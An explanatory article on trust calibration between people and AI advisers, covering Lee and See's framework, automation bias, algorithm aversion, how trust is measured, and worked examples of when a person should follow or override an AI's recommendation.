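# Trust calibration in human-AI decision-making: when people should follow AI advice, and how single decisions are scored

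## What does it mean to trust an AI adviser the right amount?

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an automated system matches what the system can do. The idea developed in research on autopilots and factory controllers. Researchers now apply it mainly to people who make decisions with AI advice, such as a doctor reading a scan or someone asking a chatbot a legal question. People tend to accept an AI's mistakes when they trust it too much and reject its good advice when they trust it too little.

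Suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan and sees nothing wrong, but the hospital's software marks a spot in the left lung as a probable tumour. She has to sign one report. Her trust in the software is an attitude, the expectation that it will help her reach a correct diagnosis when she cannot be sure of the outcome. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means changing her report to agree with the software. Trustworthiness is a property of the software and its circumstances. It depends on how well the software reads scans of this kind, from this hospital's scanner, in patients like this one.

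This division comes from Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*, a review that later work on AI advice still starts from. They define trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning that she could lose something if the agent fails. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of putting oneself at risk. Lee and See chose an attitude because they followed the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence also affect the last of these steps, so anyone who uses "trust" to mean the behaviour itself will wrongly attribute their effects to trust.

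So the radiologist can trust the software without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. With forty scans waiting, the radiologist might not have time to click through several screens to see the software's mark. She can also rely on software she does not trust, because a hospital rule requires a follow-up for every marked spot, or because she fears a lawsuit if a spot she dismissed turns out to be a tumour. Signing a report that agrees with the software is therefore weak evidence that she trusts it.

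### Misuse and disuse

Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, a paper on highly automated driving, trace the idea of calibrated trust to work that Muir published in 1987. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse, a failing of designers and managers, is automating a function without regard for the job that remains for the human, and it can produce both misuse and disuse. If a hospital buys software that reads every scan and leaves the radiologist to countersign two hundred reports a day, she will probably either sign without looking or ignore the software's marks.

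Lee and See illustrate misuse with two accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control as it flew the aircraft into a crash. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. To illustrate disuse, Lee and See describe operators in some paper mills who rejected new automated controllers, so the mills lost part of the controllers' benefit.

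Disuse often has an understandable cause. Parasuraman and Riley blame false alarms, which they trace to designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a dangerous condition arises on 1 flight in 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of such cases while sounding on only 1% of safe flights. Over 100,000 flights the alarm sounds correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times, so only about one alarm in eleven is genuine. Real systems have had similar ratios. FlightGlobal reported that the UK's aviation regulator was concerned that false terrain warnings, which were seven times as frequent as genuine ones, could make crews slower to react to a real one. A crew that expects most of these warnings to be false has judged the system correctly, but low trust does not by itself justify an override, even when it is accurate. The crew should still climb at once, because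 an unnecessary climb does little harm and ignoring a genuine warning could kill everyone on board.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the right amount of trust by three properties, and a person can do well on one and badly on another.

Calibration is the correspondence between trust and capability. If the software reads 80 scans in 100 correctly and the radiologist expects about 80, her trust is calibrated. If she expects 95 she overtrusts it, and if she expects 60 she distrusts it. (An expected score is only a stand-in for an attitude, and researchers differ on how to measure the attitude itself.)

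Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the AI's capability. For example, the radiologist might work at three hospitals that use the same software with different scanners, and the software might perform much better at one than at another.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the software reads correctly, per 100 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Her expectation, with good calibration and good resolution | 60 | 75 | 90 |
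| Her expectation, with poor resolution | 74 | 75 | 76 |
| Her expectation, with good resolution but overtrust | 70 | 85 | 100 |

With poor resolution, her trust varies by only 2 points across the hospitals, while the software's capability varies by 30. Her average expectation is exactly right, but she overtrusts the software at hospital A and distrusts it at hospital C. In the last row, she ranks the hospitals correctly and gets the size of each difference right, but she overestimates the software by 10 points at every hospital.

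Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Lee and See call the first kind functional specificity. Suppose the software finds 95% of fractures but only 65% of small tumours, and a radiologist assumes it finds 80% of both. Her trust is about right for the software overall, but too low for fractures and too high for small tumours. The second kind is temporal specificity. If a new scanner cuts the software's accuracy from 90% to 70% for two weeks, a radiologist with high temporal specificity lowers her trust for those two weeks and then raises it again. One with low temporal specificity relies on her long-run impression and doesn't notice the change.

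Lee and See hold that high scores on all three can reduce misuse and disuse. Their model is conceptual and draws on a review of many literatures, whose individual findings are less consistent. In several studies they cite, some people's trust changed substantially when the automation's capability changed, while other people's hardly changed. They also report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system they are using. If so, a high level of trust is a poor warning sign unless one also knows what the system can do.

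Trust can also match a system's reliability by luck. A radiologist who assumes every program is right 80% of the time will look perfectly calibrated when she uses one that is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, report a stricter requirement from the literature on AI, under which trust counts as calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. The usual test is to make the system better or worse and see whether people's reliance changes with it. This is close to testing for resolution, and the radiologist would fail because her trust is the same for every program.

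Even trust that passes this test does not guarantee that people will use the AI well. Kraus et al. describe calibrated trust as a state in which neither misuse nor disuse occurs. That would follow if reliance depended on trust alone, but a radiologist who knows how reliable her software is can still accept a wrong reading from it at the end of a long shift.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

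Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and disregard contrary information. It produces errors of commission, where the person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In one study, every pilot who received a false alert telling them to shut off an engine did so. Interviewed about such an alert, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the engine's power to idle. People's accounts of how they respond to a machine can differ greatly from what they do. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites experiments in which people kept depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability had fallen below about 75%, when they might have done better to ignore it.

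Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm that would do better than the alternative. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave the human's errors more readily than the algorithm's.

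Both names describe tendencies, which take many decisions to establish. A single decision can be a case of over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, or under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Refusing advice isn't always a sign of aversion. In questionnaires reported by Ciemier and colleagues in 1993, pilots said they had deliberately not followed 24.7% of commands from a system that tells them to climb or descend when two aircraft come too close. We can't judge whether that figure is too high or too low without knowing how many of those commands should have been followed.

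The same person can trust an AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Suppose a radiologist assumes her software is 80% accurate on everything, when it is 65% accurate on small tumours and 95% accurate on fractures. She will give it too much weight on small tumours and too little on fractures. Telling her to trust it less would improve her decisions about the tumours but worsen those about fractures. This is a good reason to doubt any remedy that simply raises or lowers trust overall.

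### From watching machines to taking advice

Operators in the early studies mostly watched a continuously running system, such as an autopilot or a plant controller, and decided when to step in. They had hours or years to learn how it behaved. Between about 2018 and 2023, research shifted mainly to predictive models, which are programs that learn from past cases to assign a score or label to a new one. Benk and Sokol describe how researchers extended trust calibration to medical diagnosis, law enforcement and financial investment, and most recently to language models that support personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions. In their view, the field kept its assumptions without checking whether they still held.

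One change is that the advice now comes case by case. The radiologist accepts or rejects each reading instead of switching her software on and off. She needs something like temporal specificity narrowed to a single scan, because even if she knows the software's average accuracy, she can't tell from it which of today's scans the software got wrong. She also learns about errors slowly. When an autopilot drifts off its heading, an instrument shows the error, but the biopsy that settles a disputed spot may come weeks later, or never if she dismissed the spot.

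The errors have also become harder to foresee. A human operator can learn that a controller fails in certain weather or at certain loads, but learned models can fail because of differences that people would not think relevant. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used a model that scores photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. They told one group of participants that a slight rotation, some blurring or a change of brightness could alter the model's prediction a great deal, even though the lesion was the same. The model ranked a melanoma above a harmless mole about 95% of the time on test images, but that overall record is a poor guide to whether it is right about a particular image.

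To help with this, Ventura and colleagues displayed a reliability score beside the melanoma score, showing how closely the image resembled the model's training images. In one example, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the region the model weighed most heavily overlapped 90% with an expert's outline of the lesion, but the reliability score was only 11. A doctor might know how to interpret that combination, but the study's 418 participants were lay users in the UK. Each judged 15 such cases, and short-term experience did not steadily improve the calibration of their trust. They also had difficulty distinguishing between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Lee and See's distinctions are useful to researchers, but ordinary users do not seem to make them readily.

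Language models make specificity even harder to achieve. The radiologist's software has a short list of functions, and the hospital can test each of them. A chatbot answers questions about drug doses, tenancy law or long division in the same fluent prose whether it is right or wrong, and the user has no list of what it does reliably. Recent work, including *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, applies the same framework to AI agents in settings where people have little time and many sources of information.

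Benk and Sokol think the framework fails for some decisions. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path, correctly saying it is shorter. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was trustworthy about distance, but distance was not what mattered most. Judging whether trust matches capability requires a fixed standard of correctness, and they argue that many real decisions lack one because the goals are unclear or change while the person is deliberating.

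They accept that calibration is useful where the problem is well defined, as in much of radiology, where a biopsy can usually show whether a spot is a tumour. Whether a frail patient of eighty should have the operation is a different sort of question, because her preferences may take shape while she talks it over, perhaps with the software itself, and there may be no correct answer to check the advice against.

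## How is trust compared with what the system can do?

Suppose the radiologist's answers to a questionnaire put her trust in her software at 5.2 out of 7. That is too high if the software misreads one scan in three, and perhaps too low if it misreads one in a hundred. The score measures only her trust, so to judge whether that trust is calibrated, researchers also have to measure what the software can do and find a way to compare the two.

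Many studies measure trust but not what the system can do. For their survey *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found more than 1,000 papers on the subject and kept only 96. They excluded experiments that merely compared people's trust with and without an explanation. Only two of the 96 papers came from medicine. They also noted that many health studies tried to raise trust regardless of what the system could do. Such a study can be reported as a success even if it made participants worse at catching errors.

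### Trust questionnaires

Researchers distinguish perceived trust, which people report about themselves, from demonstrated trust, which researchers infer from what people do. Demonstrated trust is reliance, and researchers who call it trust assume that people use a system more when they trust it more.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. About 40% measured perceived trust, 26% measured behaviour and 20% measured both. The rest offered frameworks or theoretical models without a user study measuring either.

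In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a questionnaire that appears in 16 of the studies surveyed by Wischnewski and colleagues, more than any other. People rate its twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some express trust, such as "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system", and others express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system".

Researchers often reverse the distrust answers and average everything into one score. On a seven-point scale, someone who gives a 6 both to "I can trust the system" and to "I am wary of the system" is scored 6 and 2, which average to 4. Someone with no opinion who picks the midpoint twice also gets 4. This matters if people can trust and distrust a system at the same time, and Scharowski and Perrig (2024) found evidence that they can. Their 1,485 participants observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy versions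 of a self-driving car and a chatbot. The results supported a newer questionnaire written for AI and suggested that the one by Jian and colleagues needs some revision.

Other questionnaires divide trust into parts, and many separate the system's performance from its process (how well the person understands its workings) and its purpose (what its makers intended). Few researchers analyse the parts separately, according to Wischnewski and colleagues, although only the performance part corresponds to accuracy. A radiologist who admires the company that made her software can score higher overall without expecting the software to read more scans correctly. Some studies instead ask a single question about trust, which interrupts people less but is less reliable.

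### Varying the system's reliability

Most of the studies in the survey tested calibration by comparing people's trust in more and less reliable systems. Researchers who use this test call trust calibrated if people report more trust in the more reliable system. Chen and colleagues, for example, gave participants systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. De Visser and colleagues had each participant work with one system whose reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then 0%.

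Comparing trust ratings for systems of different reliability can show that trust responds to capability, which a study with only one level of reliability can't. But it checks only whether the ratings come in the right order. Suppose people give a 90% reliable system an average trust rating of 5.5 and a 60% reliable system 5.0. With enough participants the difference will be statistically significant, even though 5.0 may be far too high for a system that fails four times in ten. We can't tell, because no point on a seven-point scale means "60% reliable". Mehrotra and colleagues make the same criticism about trust that is too low. People may trust a perfect system slightly more than a nearly perfect one and still trust both much too little.

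Some researchers measure trust at several levels of reliability and calculate the correlation between the two. Merritt and colleagues called this correlation trust sensitivity and warned that a very sensitive person might overreact when reliability changes. The correlation would not show this overreaction, because it can be a perfect 1 whether a person's trust falls by 2 points or by 40 for every 10-point drop in reliability.

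### Asking people to estimate accuracy

Researchers can avoid the problem of units by asking people how often they think the system is right and subtracting its actual accuracy from their estimate. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot 100 legal questions, 50 about common problems and 50 about rare ones. She guesses that it answers 90% correctly, but the true figure is 80%, so she overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points. Later she reads that the chatbot is right 80% of the time and lowers her guess to match.

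| | Common questions | Rare questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's true accuracy | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| Her first guess | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Error in her first guess | −6 | +26 | +10 |
| Her second guess | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Error in her second guess | −16 | +16 | 0 |

Her errors on the two kinds of question now cancel out, so the usual subtraction gives an overall error of zero, and she is perfectly calibrated by that measure. If we ignore the signs, her errors on the two kinds of question average 16 points both before and after. She still overestimates the chatbot on rare questions, and she now underestimates it by more than before on common ones, where it is nearly always right. Errors can also cancel between people. If one tenant guesses 70% and another 90%, their average guess of 80% is exactly right, even though each of them is off by 10 points.

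Researchers also have to choose which measure of the system's performance to subtract from the trust rating. In a study of skin-lesion software, Ventura and colleagues had participants use sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. They paid a bonus to the 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best. They then compared the ratings with several benchmarks, including the software's overall accuracy, its accuracy on the 15 cases a participant had seen, and its recall, which is the share of actual melanomas it detected. The case-by-case trust ratings matched the software's accuracy on the cases participants had seen, while scores on a general 30-item trust questionnaire mostly matched recall. Ventura and colleagues suspect that these matches may be due to chance, and a different benchmark would have led to a different conclusion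 about the same people.

When people see so few cases, the accuracy they experience can differ greatly from the system's overall accuracy. A system that is right 80% of the time will get 12 out of 15 right on average, but 10 or 14 would not be unusual. If a participant sees 10 correct predictions and estimates 67% accuracy, her estimate matches what she saw but is 13 percentage points below the system's overall accuracy.

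Ventura and colleagues also found that scores on the general questionnaire barely depended on which cases people had seen. They had divided the cases into five sets, and the software performed better on some sets than on others. The set a person received explained 6.4% of the variance (the differences between people's scores) in the case-by-case trust ratings, but only 0.2% in the questionnaire scores. When they replaced the case-by-case ratings with the ratings' distances from the benchmarks, the share explained rose to about 31% on average. They took this as a sign that participants had noticed the differences in quality. But some of the rise is arithmetic, because subtracting a different benchmark for each set makes the distances differ even if everyone gives the same rating.

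### Inferring trust from behaviour

Wischnewski and colleagues counted 18 papers that compared people's reliance with an ideal. For instance, Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images. They could check each image themselves or hand it over to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could use the aid's reliability to work out how many images a person should hand over. In one illustration, handing over 18 images counts as over-trust and handing over 10 counts as under-trust.

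Unlike a questionnaire score, this measure has a clear zero point, but it may reflect something other than trust. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that a participant might hand over 18 images simply to save herself work. The ideal number also depends on the rewards. If the experimenters gave more credit for speed, the ideal number would rise, and a participant who handed over the same number of images could go from over-trust to under-trust, even though neither the aid nor her opinion of it had changed.

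### How well stated trust predicts behaviour

Researchers could use reliance as a substitute for trust if people acted on their trust and little else. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured trust and reliance in the same people. They showed 208 crowdworkers eight claims each from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents containing the evidence the model had used, and had five minutes to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Afterwards they filled in a trust questionnaire with a five-point scale.

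The correlation between a person's trust score and how often they used the prediction was .425, so differences in trust account for about 18% of the variance in use (.425² = .181). Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports the same correlation, but it reprints this experiment, so it isn't a second finding.

The true correlation could be stronger or weaker than .425. Eight decisions per person are a noisy measure of how often someone accepts predictions, and this noise weakens the correlation. If someone had a steady 55% chance of accepting each prediction, their acceptance rate would still vary by about 18 percentage points from one set of eight claims to another. Other features of the design could have strengthened the correlation. People filled in the questionnaire last, so those who had often used the predictions may have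 concluded that they must trust the system. The questionnaire covered intentions as well as beliefs, and intentions are close to behaviour.

Warren and colleagues split the participants into three groups who saw different kinds of explanation. Within each group, they report a negative correlation between trust and agreement (−.35, −.17 and −.35), which doesn't fit the positive correlation they report overall. Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one if the groups differ greatly in their average trust and agreement, but these groups did not differ significantly in either. The three figures average −.29, exactly the correlation the paper gives for trust and the use of evidence, so they may belong to that analysis instead. Sun repeats them unchanged. The figure of 18% is provisional until this discrepancy is resolved.

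Even if the correlation of .425 is correct, it does not measure calibration, because it counts using a correct prediction and using an incorrect one both as agreement. Half of the AI's predictions were wrong by design, and participants used 73% of the correct ones and 36% of the incorrect ones. A person who trusted the system completely and used all eight predictions would fit the trend well and be wrong four times.

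The participants could also check the AI's work, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. Those who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more. Trust may predict behaviour better when people have nothing to check, such as when they get into a self-driving car as passengers.

### Are trust and reliance measured as different things?

Benk and Sokol criticize researchers for defining trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different things but measuring them in largely the same way. Researchers have measured both by counting how many times a person agrees with an AI. The usual test, in which the experimenter changes the system and observes people's reliance, does not measure an attitude. Calling the result "trust" only adds an untested claim about why people behaved as they did.

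One paper quoted in the review by Mehrotra and colleagues defines appropriate trust as the fraction of tasks in which people used the model's prediction when it was right and did not use it when it was wrong. The paper adds that this is effectively the accuracy of people's final decisions. If each question has two possible answers and researchers count any answer that matches the model's as use, a participant who knows every answer will get a perfect score for appropriate trust without ever looking at the model's predictions.

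The confusion also occurs when a questionnaire score is called reliance. Warren and colleagues call the score on their questionnaire "subjective trust", while Sun's thesis uses "subjective reliance" for the same score, from the same participants and answers.

A defender of trust measures can reply that this objection applies to studies that measure only behaviour, which make up about a quarter of those in the Mehrotra review. Researchers who use questionnaires or ask for estimates measure something else, which sometimes differs from behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The information helped people calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability, but barely changed their willingness to take its advice. If Bauhs and Cooke had recorded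 only behaviour, they might have concluded that people had learned nothing. More information would probably not have helped these people, because their beliefs had already improved.

Mehrotra and colleagues add that questionnaires capture trust as a nuanced belief better than behaviour does, since people rely on systems for reasons other than trust. Some situations also provide hardly any behaviour to count. For example, a person deciding whether to let an automated car drive accepts or rejects the whole system, and researchers might want to know what she expects of it before she decides.

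The results from Ventura and colleagues weaken part of this defence. Their participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy correlated at .87 to .93. If a trust rating is nearly the same as an accuracy estimate, researchers could ask only for the estimate, which they can check. But people who answer three similar questions about each of fifteen cases may start giving the same answer to all three out of habit.

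Mehrotra and colleagues favour combining several kinds of measure. The most informative combination is probably the person's estimate of the system's accuracy on each type of case and a record of what they did in those cases. Suppose the radiologist correctly estimates that her software finds 95% of fractures, but she overrides a third of the fractures it marks. Her trust is not the problem, and her overrides may not be either, because that also depends on how well she reads fractures without the software, which no measure of her trust includes.

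## When is following the advice the right choice?

Under the standard most researchers use, people should follow AI advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. A radiologist who often overrides her software may be rejecting good advice or catching the software's mistakes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, applies this standard to each output separately, measuring a lawyer's reliance by how often she accepts correct output and how often she catches incorrect output.

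A person cannot use this standard to decide whether to follow advice, because she does not yet know whether the advice is right. Researchers can only grade her choice afterwards, and the grade may depend on luck. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that neither borrower is likely to default, but one repays and the other defaults. By the common standard, a loan officer who accepted both predictions would have relied appropriately on the AI in the first case and over-relied on it in the second, although nothing she could have seen distinguished the two.

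### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld call this way of judging outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which a person relies appropriately if she accepts the advice when the AI can be expected to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. Suppose people get 60% of cases right and the AI gets 99.999% right. Someone who is unsure of the answer and follows the AI has chosen well, even if the AI turns out to be wrong in that case.

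Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise two further objections to the common standard in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. First, it doesn't separate forming an accurate belief about how often the AI is right from choosing well given that belief. People who have the right belief and still choose badly may need a better display or a stronger incentive to think. Second, grading a decision only as right or wrong leaves out how close the choice was. Whether a person follows the AI or her own judgment hardly matters if the AI has a 71% chance of being right and she has a 70% chance, but it matters a great deal if the chances are 95% and 20%.

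Grading a strategy is difficult because the AI's expected performance depends on what information goes into the estimate. Fok and Weld mention past accuracy, the details of the case, the particular recommendation and any accompanying explanation. Their example is a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snowy landscapes. Leaving it on in the snow is a sound strategy if we consider only its overall record, but a poor one if we think the photographer should have taken the snow into account. Similarly, a radiologist who signs whatever her software reports, without opening the scan, would pass a strategy grade based only on overall accuracy. To grade her strategy, researchers have to decide what she should have noticed, and they could reasonably disagree about that, whereas grading the outcome requires only the correct answer.

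Luck is also less of a problem when researchers compare groups. If they randomly assign 200 people to two interfaces and show everyone the same cases, the unlucky cases affect both groups equally. The researchers still won't know how close either group came to the best achievable result, because a perfect score may be impossible. Outcome grading is fairest if the person could have discovered the error in time, as when a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists. The strategy grade seems better for judging whether someone chose well under uncertainty, as long as researchers state what information they expected that person to use.

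A person can score well on either measure of reliance and still make many wrong decisions. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery gets 80% of the images right and Blake gets 50%. Both can always tell whether the AI is right, and they follow it only when it is. Their reliance is equally good, but Avery ends up with 82% of the images right (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake with 55%.

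### The chance that the AI is right when you disagree

To use the strategy standard, the radiologist needs to know how likely the software is to be right when its answer differs from hers. Suppose there are two possible answers, tumour or no tumour. The software is right with probability *a*, and she is right with probability *h* when working alone. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The probability that only the software is right is then *a*(1 − *h*), and the probability that only she is right is *h*(1 − *a*). The chance that the software is right, given that they disagree, is

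*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

If the software is right 80% of the time and she is right 65% of the time, 100 scans divide up like this:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 52 | 13 |
| Radiologist wrong | 28 | 7 |

She and the software disagree on 41 scans, and the software is right on 28 of those, or 68%. When they agree, they are right on 52 of 59 scans, or 88%. So when they disagree, she should follow the software, but with less confidence than its overall accuracy of 80% suggests.

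The formula gives more than 50% when the software is more accurate than the radiologist, and less than 50% when it is less accurate. Even software that is right 95% of the time is right in only 37% of its disagreements with a radiologist who is right 97% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the two can disagree and both be wrong. This lowers each one's chance of being right but doesn't change which is more likely to be right.

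In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) treat independence as an idealized baseline, in which neither the person nor the AI has seen the other's answer. Even then, their errors may not be independent, because a blurred scan is hard for both. Suppose the software and the radiologist are as accurate as before, but both are wrong on 15 scans in 100 instead of 7. The software alone is then right on 20 scans and the radiologist alone on 5, so the software is right in 80% of their disagreements. These shared errors make the software more reliable when the two disagree, but they also reduce the possible gain from working together. If the radiologist always knew whom to believe, she could get 93 scans right with independent errors but only 85 with these shared ones.

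At the other extreme, if they never made a mistake on the same scan, the software would be right in 64% of disagreements. Correlation between their errors changes how often each is right when they disagree, but it can't make the less accurate party more likely to be right overall.

Knowledge of the particular case can change whether a person should follow the advice. Suppose a scanner fault cuts the software's accuracy to 55%, while the person using it remains 65% accurate. The software is now right in only 40% of their disagreements, so the person should keep their own answer. Campagner and colleagues use the term "broken leg" for cases in which a person correctly identifies an algorithm's error. The term comes from an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg.

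### Errors with and without a pattern

A person should override a more accurate AI only if she can recognize its errors. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people can identify, from random errors, which have no identifiable pattern. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate.

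In 2008, Wang and colleagues discussed a case in which automation is 99% reliable and a person is right 50% of the time. They considered it appropriate to always rely on the automation. If there are two possible answers, the person does no better than chance, so her disagreement is no evidence that the automation is wrong, and it is still 99% likely to be right. If she always follows it, she will accept about 10 wrong answers in 1,000 decisions. The common standard counts all 10 as over-reliance, but overriding the automation by guesswork would lose far more correct answers than it gained.

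Always following the better adviser gets more answers right, on average, than following it in most cases chosen at random. Suppose the first radiologist accepts her software's answer in a random 68% of disagreements because it is right in 68% of them. She will get about 75 scans in 100 right, compared with 80 if she had always followed it. Always following it can't produce complementary performance, though, because the pair can then do no better than the software alone. Campagner and colleagues report a more general result by Peng and colleagues, that a person and an AI generally can't outperform the better of the two if the rule for combining their answers considers only their overall accuracy.

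To do better, the radiologist needs a fairly strong sign that separates the software's errors from its successes. Suppose the image is slightly blurred in 6 of the 13 disputed scans that the software got wrong and in 10 of the 28 that it got right. Blur is a warning sign, since it appears in a larger share of the errors. But if she overrides the software on every blurred scan, she corrects 6 errors and introduces 10, and the number of correct reports falls from 80 to 76. Now suppose a metal implant is visible in 9 of the 13 errors and 3 of the 28 successes. Overriding the software on those scans corrects 9 errors and introduces 3, which raises the number of correct reports from 80 to 86.

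In this example, a sign justifies an override only if it is more than 28/13 (about 2.2) times as common among the software's errors as among its successes. With the figures from Wang and colleagues, it would have to be more than 99 times as common. As an AI improves relative to its user, the user needs stronger evidence to overrule it, so a vague feeling that something looks odd becomes a worse reason to do so.

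A person deciding whether to follow an AI's advice also has to know when its accuracy changes. In Talone's (2019) *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, people guarded the perimeter of a search area in virtual reality while a robot looked for target objects inside. The robot was 90% reliable in some environments and 10% reliable in others. Compared with participants who received minimal information about the robot's reliability, those who received complete information, including what affected it, relied on the robot more when it performed well and less when it performed poorly. The consequences of missing an object did not affect how appropriately participants relied on the robot. Because the robot's reliability differed so much between environments, such information would probably help less with an AI whose accuracy varies less.

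### Estimating both chances for each case

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right on each case. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, such as age, occupation and years of education. The AI was right on 70% of the cases in the experiment. Its confidence scores matched how often it was right, so each score could be used as the AI's chance of being right on that case.

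Estimating the person's chance of being right was harder. Ma and colleagues could not simply ask participants, because a small preliminary study had found no relation between people's confidence and their accuracy. Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. A program inferred a set of if-then rules from the answers, and the participant could correct the rules. For each new case, the program found the 10 most similar cases with known answers, applied the participant's rules to them, and calculated how often the rules gave the right answer. The less similar a case was to the new one, the closer the program moved its contribution to 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

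In a test with 30 people, the estimates had a correlation of .482 with actual accuracy. On cases where only the person or only the AI was right, the method picked the right one 76.4% of the time. A simpler method, which favoured the AI whenever the AI's confidence exceeded 70%, did so 66.7% of the time.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants, and the program used the estimates differently for three groups. One group saw both estimates. Another had to answer before seeing the AI's advice when the person was estimated to be more likely than the AI to be right, and otherwise saw the advice immediately. For the third group, the program withheld the AI's answer in those cases and showed only an explanation of the AI's reasoning.

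| Group | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI advice with its confidence | 72.0% |
| Both chances displayed | 75.8% |
| Own answer first when the person is likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| AI's answer withheld when the person is likelier to be right | 75.4% |

All three groups beat both the AI and the people working without it. The improvement over the group that saw just the AI's confidence was statistically significant only for the group that sometimes answered first (*p* = .027, against .078 for the other two). The groups improved mainly by rejecting more wrong advice.

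People had limited room to improve, because working alone they were already right on about 80% of the cases where the AI was right, leaving roughly 14 cases in 100 where the AI could have corrected them. The experiment also can't separate the value of the estimates from the value of making people think first, since no group answered first on every case. In the group that saw both chances, a quarter of the participants ignored the estimates, and some doubted that a program could judge their ability.

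When the AI was right but the program expected the person to do better, the group that could not see the AI's answer made more mistakes than the other two groups. The participants were lay people making low-stakes predictions from a few facts, and the method needs similar cases with known answers. Ma and colleagues do not claim that it would work for doctors, whose skill may be harder to reduce to a list of rules.

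### When one error costs more than the other

The answer more likely to be right can be the worse choice when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose a missed tumour does 100 units of harm and a needless follow-up does 5. Campagner and colleagues describe two rules for combining the person's judgement with the AI's. Diagnostic alertness means reporting a disease if either the person or the AI does, and diagnostic skepticism means reporting it only if both do. The table applies these rules to 100 scans with a tumour and 100 without. The software is again right on 80% of scans and the radiologist on 65%, and their errors are independent.

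| Rule | Tumours missed | Needless follow-ups | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the software | 20 | 20 | 2,100 |
| Report a tumour if either does | 7 | 48 | 940 |
| Report a tumour only if both do | 48 | 7 | 4,835 |

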